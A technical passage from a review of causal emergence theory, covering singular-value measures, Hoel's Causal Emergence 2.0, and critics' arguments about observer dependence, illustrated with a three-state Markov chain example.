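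ΔJ* = (1/*k*) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ ln|λᵢ| − (1/*n*) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ ln|λᵢ| + η

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of *A*, ordered from largest to smallest absolute value. Each is the factor by which *A* multiplies a pattern that otherwise keeps its shape. One example is the temperatures of four connected points as they cool. With η set to zero, the best single macro-variable is the pattern that fades most slowly, with an eigenvalue of about 0.87. The formula gives a gain of about 0.67 natural-log units, because the three discarded patterns fade faster and had lowered the average.

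The last term, η, limits how much uncertainty per variable the coarse-graining may remove. Without it, shrinking the macro-variables would raise the score indefinitely, as it can in NIS. But the maximum causal emergence depends directly on η. For the paper's random walk, *A* is the identity matrix, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and the maximum equals 0.35, the value the researchers chose for η. The best coarse-graining is not unique, since many mixtures of the leading patterns give the same score.

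*SVD-based Causal Emergence for Gaussian Iterative Systems* (*Physical Review E*, 2025) extends Γ to the same kind of system. Γ depends on the singular values of Σ⁻¹ and *A*ᵀΣ⁻¹*A*, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. The first set measures how precisely the present state determines the next, and the second measures how precisely the present state can be inferred from the next. The formula doesn't contain the range *L* that continuous EI requires. Emergence is again the increase in an average when small or zero singular values are dropped, but here the average is of the singular values' logarithms.

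One test has two growing quantities and a redundant copy of each. The method correctly reduces the four variables to two and gives a degree of clear emergence of 0.40, but this score depends on the units. Multiplying all four variables by ten increases the noise variance a hundredfold, and the paper's formula then gives −0.17 for the same system. The stated link with EI is also weaker than it looks. The two measures of emergence are exactly proportional under a condition the paper gives, but that condition makes every singular value of *A*ᵀΣ⁻¹*A* equal to 1 and the EI-based measure zero.

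The practical results are more encouraging. The researchers trained an ordinary neural network on the noisy epidemic data from the NIS+ experiments to predict both the next state and the covariance of its prediction errors. Two singular values exceeded the threshold of 5, and the degree of vague emergence was 0.87. The coarse-graining resembled the one NIS+ had learned, and emergence peaked at about the same noise level, but the new method didn't require training an encoder. For nonlinear systems such as this one, the method averages many local linear approximations, which fail where the dynamics are flat or infinitely steep. The researchers also warn that the result depends strongly on the time step when time is continuous, and that scarce or noisy data can make the learned dynamics unreliable.

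### Causal Emergence 2.0

Hoel has since revised his theory, borrowing Zhang's method. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) follows a path of successive mergers from the micro description to a macro one, instead of looking for the single scale with the highest EI. He records how much each step adds to determinism minus degeneracy. This difference is EI without the factor log₂ *n*, so having more states no longer raises or lowers a description's score by itself. The sum of the gains is the causal emergence, and their spread across the steps is the "emergent complexity". *Patterns* published the theory in January 2026 as *Quantifying emergent complexity*.

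Following a path through all possible mergers brings back the search problem, so Hoel suggests using singular values as a shortcut. He discards the largest one, which is at least 1 in every transition matrix and so gives no information about a particular system. He then subtracts the average of the remaining values from the largest of them. This corrects the worst entries in the table above, since pure noise and complete convergence now both score zero. The original four-state example scores 2/3, which equals its gain under a version of Hoel's theory that uses sufficiency (how reliably a cause produces its effect) and necessity (how rarely the effect occurs without it).

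Hoel tests the estimate on a system of eight states in two groups of four, which moves at random among the states within a group. Merging each group leaves EI at 1 bit, so there is no emergence under the original theory, but there is under the new one. He then gradually raises the chance that the system stays in its current state. His estimate declines smoothly, as the full calculation does, but Zhang's measure drops to zero at the first change. The criticism is fair for Hoel's very low threshold, though a higher one would keep the two large singular values separate from the rest for a while, as it did in the noisy Boolean network.

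The singular values can also suggest structure on several scales. Hoel compared two systems with similar large groups, one of which also had smaller groups inside them. He counted the singular values above the average, again leaving out the largest, and found one in the simpler system and three in the other, which agrees with his path analysis. Two systems are weak evidence, and Hoel presents the method as just one proposal for adapting Zhang's work.

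## Does causal emergence depend on the observer?

Causal emergence depends on the observer if whether we find it depends on the observer's choices, such as which states to merge or which measure to use. Hoel holds that macro-level causation is a fact about the system, while his critics attribute it to how the system is described. Zhang has seemed to take both sides at different times.

### Hoel's case for an objective fact

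Hoel assumes that the micro description fixes every possible macro description, so redescribing a system cannot add causal structure to it. He argues that each system has a "causal capacity", much as a telephone line has a fixed capacity. This is the highest effective information (EI) that any permitted description of the system can reach, and in his account some systems reach it only at the macro level.

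The system also limits what an observer can find. Suppose the rows of a transition matrix are all rearrangements of one another and its columns have equal sums. Weighting the states equally then already gives the highest possible mutual information, so no coarse-graining can raise EI. The weak point in Hoel's argument is its dependence on which operations are "permitted". He allows modellers to merge states, leave variables out or fix initial conditions, and the causal capacity rises as more operations are allowed.

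In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) add that very few descriptions are any good. Their five-state example has one source state, two states that form a cycle and two sinks. Only five of its 52 possible descriptions contributed to the score, and the one that separated source, cycle and sinks contributed most. They also built systems with 877 possible descriptions in which only one macro description contributed. They write that macro descriptions that merely compressed the micro one would be "useful only for an observer's convenience".

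This is good evidence that once observers pick a measure, they can't choose where it peaks, but it isn't evidence that they picked the right measure.

### Aaronson on uniform weights

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the whole effect comes from the weights the experiment assigns to the states. In his example, seven of eight states lead to state 1 and the eighth leads to itself. The micro EI is 0.54 bits, and merging the seven states raises it to 1 bit. But if the macro experiment kept the micro weights, 7/8 and 1/8, the macro EI would also be 0.54 bits. The micro-state is always at least as informative as the macro-state, because anyone who knows the micro-state can work out the macro-state.

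Aaronson calls this "a normalization issue". He accepts that higher-level causes exist, such as an itch that makes him scratch his nose, but he denies that they are a problem for reductionism.

Hoel had anticipated the objection. In a passage Aaronson quotes, Hoel writes that the experimenter's weights reveal "a causal structure that already exists", and that nature itself may push a system into its macro-states about equally often. Aaronson answers that unknown influences could produce many other distributions. Hoel then sent him a five-page response, but Aaronson stood by his view.

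Jansma and Hoel offer a better defence of equal weights, which they treat as a randomised trial at each level. To learn what a light switch does, one compares "up" with "down" without counting the atoms in each position. This is a sensible way to study a switch, but it doesn't show that the switch carries information its atoms lack.

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal Emergence Is Widespread Across Measures of Causation*, tested whether the result depends on EI or on equal weights. They applied a dozen measures of causation, from fields including philosophy, psychology and statistics, to a system that alternates between two groups of eight states. They used equal weights, long-run frequencies and "local" weights, which cover only states similar to the present one. Every measure showed emergence in some cases. The only combination of measure and weights that showed none was overall EI with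 long-run weights, which is Aaronson's case.

They reply that single transitions can still show emergence under those weights. They also think long-run weights are wrong for measuring causation, because a switch's control over its bulb would then depend on how often people used the switch.

The agreement between measures is weaker evidence than it seems. Comolatti and Hoel themselves show that nearly all the measures combine sufficiency and necessity, so they are far from a dozen independent tests. The macro description is also used to predict only which group of states comes next, which is easier than predicting the exact state, and the micro-state predicts the next group with certainty too.

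Comolatti and Hoel's discussion of how to weight alternatives arguably supports the view that causal emergence depends on the observer. If a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, weighting all alternatives equally makes the Queen of England as much to blame as your friend, since she could have watered it too. Comolatti and Hoel therefore prefer local weights, but someone has to decide which alternatives are close enough to count.

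### Dewhurst on causal powers

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, questions whether EI measures the right kind of causation. EI relies on interventionism, which defines causes by what happens when we change things. Dewhurst regards this as an account of how scientists explain and predict, and he doubts that it can establish new causal powers at the macro level. It is also impossible to set a macro-state without setting a micro-state, so the effect is hard to attribute to the macro level alone. He concludes that Hoel's emergence is epistemic, meaning that the macro description is more informative but nothing new has appeared in the world.

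This doesn't make emergence arbitrary. Dewhurst uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns", as developed by James Ladyman and Don Ross. Roughly, a pattern is real if it supports predictions and encodes something about the system more efficiently than a state-by-state record would. Whether an encoding is more efficient is objective, even though people's interests affect which patterns they look for.

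Comolatti and Hoel respond that scientists use causation without metaphysical commitments. They say that whether a macro gain means more causal work, more information or more explanation depends on the measure. That is a reasonable position for a working scientist, but it concedes most of Dewhurst's point, and an argument against reductionism needs the gain to mean more causal work.

### Eberhardt and Lee on ambiguous interventions

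In *Causal Emergence*, Frederick Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object that setting a macro-state is ambiguous when the micro-states merged into it have different effects. Their submitted draft used the example of total cholesterol, which includes HDL and LDL. These have opposite effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising total cholesterol depends on which kind is raised. Hoel removes the ambiguity by weighting the micro-states equally, but Eberhardt and Lee reply that this distribution is "extraneous to the system". They also show that Hoel's theory can violate closure.

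A referee of Eberhardt and Lee's paper partly defended Hoel in a report that the journal published. The referee pointed out that merging causes with opposite effects should lower EI, so a search for the highest EI should avoid such mergers. This is often true, but the search can still favour merging causes whose effects differ more mildly, as in the three-state example that Zhang's group took from Eberhardt and Lee. The referee also saw nothing wrong with using equal weights to study a system's mechanism rather than its actual activity.

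The states merged into a macro-state don't have to be identical. In one of Hoel's eight-state chains, seven states have different rows in the transition matrix, but merging them is harmless because none leads outside the group. Merging causes problems when the states differ in which macro-state they lead to.

Jansma and Hoel say that Causal Emergence 2.0, which measures determinism minus degeneracy, avoids these mathematical criticisms. Yet they don't require closure. They report that checking for it made no significant difference to their results, but they don't show the data.

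### One chain, several verdicts

This reference's own example, a chain of three states, separates the choices behind a verdict:

| Present state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Once the system is in state 1 or 2, it stays there. From state 3, it moves to state 1 or 2 with equal probability and never returns. The mean row of the transition matrix is (1/2, 1/2, 0). The first two rows each diverge from this mean by 1 bit and the third is identical to it, so EI is 2/3 of a bit.

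Suppose we merge states 2 and 3 into a macro-state B and rename state 1 as A. A always leads to A. State 2 always stays in B, but state 3 does so only half the time. If states 2 and 3 have equal weights, B leads to B with probability 3/4, and EI is 0.55 bits. If their weights are their long-run frequencies, state 3 has a weight of zero, B always leads to B, and EI is 1 bit.

| States merged | Weights inside the merged state | Measure | Micro | Macro | Emergence? |
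|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | equal | EI | 0.67 | 0.55 | no |
| 2 and 3 | long-run | EI | 0.67 | 1.00 | yes |
| 1 and 2 | long-run | EI | 0.67 | 0 | no |
| 2 and 3 | equal | determinism − degeneracy | 0.42 | 0.55 | yes |
| none | none | rank test | – | – | yes (degree 0.37) |

The same chain can show causal emergence or not, depending on the weights, the states merged and the measure used. With equal weights, states 2 and 3 merged, and EI as the measure, it shows no causal emergence. With long-run weights instead, it does, but not if states 1 and 2 are merged rather than 2 and 3. It also shows causal emergence with equal weights and states 2 and 3 merged if determinism minus degeneracy replaces EI.

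The merged state also shows why Eberhardt and Lee worry about ambiguity. If we set the system to B by choosing state 2, it stays in B with certainty, but if we choose state 3, it stays with probability 1/2. The average, 3/4, is wrong for both. The error grows over time. If the system starts in an even mixture of states 2 and 3, the real probability that it is in B stays at 3/4 from the first step on, while the probability given by the equal-weight macro matrix drops to 9/16 after two steps and continues to fall towards zero.

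Causal Emergence 2.0 still counts this merger as a gain, so the closure objection applies to it. Jansma and Hoel have a stronger case when they say that emergence under the new measure doesn't depend on equal macro weights. If the macro experiment inherits the micro weights, setting A one-third of the time and B two-thirds, the macro score is 0.46, still above the micro score of 0.42. The macro description carries less information than the micro one (0.46 bits against 0.67), but that is a larger share of its maximum (1 bit against 1.58).

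### Zhang's three statements

Zhang suggested, when discussing NIS+, that emergence exists partly in the observer's subjective world and that the network can serve as an objective "machine observer". A trained network replaces one person's intuition with a procedure that others can repeat. But people still choose the measure, the tolerance for errors and the scale of the macro-variables, and changing that scale can change the score.

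In the singular-value paper, Zhang and colleagues went further, writing that emergence is "an intrinsic and objective property of Markov dynamics" because their definitions use no coarse-graining. They added that the problems of ambiguity and failed closure do not arise in their framework.

In November 2026, Liu and Zhang called emergence observer-dependent because different coarse-grainings keep different distinctions. They say that choosing the best coarse-graining by optimisation reduces this dependence, but only for a given attribute and given constraints.

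The second and third statements mostly concern different things, although they sound contradictory. Zhang and colleagues describe a number that anyone can calculate from a given matrix, while Liu and Zhang discuss a comparison between two descriptions. Liu and Zhang also say that the result is "determined, not subjective" once the researcher fixes the coarse-graining, the attribute and the rules. Both papers can be right if "objective" means that the same inputs always give the same answer.

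The two papers conflict if "objective" means free of all choices, and in that sense the later paper is right. The rank test needs no grouping or weights, but someone still has to list the states. A researcher who leaves out state 3 of the chain above, because the system never returns to it, gets a two-state matrix with full rank and no emergence. Liu and Zhang also treat Γ per state as one of several possible attributes.

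None of this shows a change of mind. Liu was not an author of the singular-value paper, and the 2026 paper reinterprets that paper's method without retracting the claim. On the new interpretation, the singular values can be used to show that a suitable coarse-graining exists, but not to identify it. That is too strong if "suitable" includes exact closure. In the three-state chain, the only two-state grouping with closure merges states 1 and 2, and it lowers Γ per state from 0.74 to 0.71.

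### The 2026 criterion

Liu and Zhang state their definition in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, but the idea is simple. A coarse-graining shows emergence if it meets three conditions:

1. It is allowed, meaning that it respects whatever structure or practical limits the researcher has specified.
2. It is nontrivial, so it does more than rename things.
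3. It improves a chosen attribute, under a stated rule for what counts as better.

The attribute can be EI, but it needn't involve causation, or even any change over time. In one example, Liu and Zhang turned irregular polygons with 81 corners into polygons with nine by averaging each run of nine neighbouring corners. They measured how far each polygon was from rotational symmetry and from dihedral symmetry, which also involves reflections. For the first polygon, the rotational distance fell from 1.65 to 0.83 and the dihedral distance from 0.55 to 0.08, so symmetry emerged. For the second, the rotational distance rose from 7.16 to 7.84 while the dihedral distance fell from 0.53 to 0.04. Liu and Zhang required both distances to fall, so they concluded that symmetry had not emerged, but a researcher interested only in dihedral symmetry would have concluded that it had.

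They also reduced two 450-node networks to nine nodes each by merging their communities. Three measures of cohesion rose in one network and fell in the other. They acknowledge that such comparisons vary the system rather than the observer. In the three-state chain, by contrast, the system stays fixed and only the observer's choices vary.

They advise fixing the attribute and constraints first and then looking for the coarse-graining with the best score. This stops researchers from picking a flattering description afterwards, but several descriptions may tie for the best score, or the best score may still be lower than the micro score. Both happen in the three-state chain with equal weights, where merging states 1 and 3 gives the same 0.55 bits as merging 2 and 3, below the micro score of 0.67. Two observers could therefore follow the same procedure and disagree about whether to group state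 3 with state 1 or state 2.

Liu and Zhang warn that, with such a broad definition, a finding of emergence may only mean that "a preferred description scores better by a preferred measure" unless there are independent reasons for those choices. They also say that meeting the criterion doesn't establish strong emergence in the philosophical sense.

### How far the NIS+ constraint answers the critics

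Yang and colleagues maximise EI only among macro descriptions that can predict the next micro-state accurately. Liu and Zhang present this kind of constraint as a correction to Hoel's original procedure, which Eberhardt and Lee had criticised for ignoring closure. But they distinguish two requirements for a usable description. The macro-state must adequately represent the micro-states it summarises, and the macro-dynamics must match the coarse-grained micro-dynamics.

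Perfect prediction would guarantee closure, because a macro-state that determined the next micro-state exactly would also determine the next macro-state. In practice, NIS+ tolerates some error and measures it on recorded data, so a low error doesn't guarantee closure. Suppose that 1% of the starting states in a recording of the three-state chain are state 3, and that a model merges states 2 and 3 and always predicts state 2 as the successor of B. Its predictions are wrong only once in 200 steps, but if an experimenter sets the system to state 3, they are wrong half the time. NIS+ gives rare states extra weight in training, which helps, but it can't do this for states that never appear in the recording.

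Closure doesn't guarantee accurate reconstruction either. In the four-state system where three states transition randomly among themselves, merging those three satisfies closure exactly, but the macro-state provides no information about which of them comes next.

The constraint also does little to answer the objection about extraneous distributions. NIS+ still calculates EI with uniform weights, and the random numbers its decoder adds amount to another average over the members of a macro-state. The constraint therefore protects well against empty descriptions such as the constant map, but it only partly answers Eberhardt and Lee.

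A direct test would start the system from different micro-states that share a macro-state and compare the outcomes. This is easy with simulated birds but much harder with brains. Liu and Zhang define a suitable score, the largest mismatch between coarse-graining before evolving the system and coarse-graining afterward, over a chosen set of micro-states. For the three-state chain with states 2 and 3 merged using long-run weights, the mismatch in probability is 1/2 if the set includes state 3 and zero otherwise.
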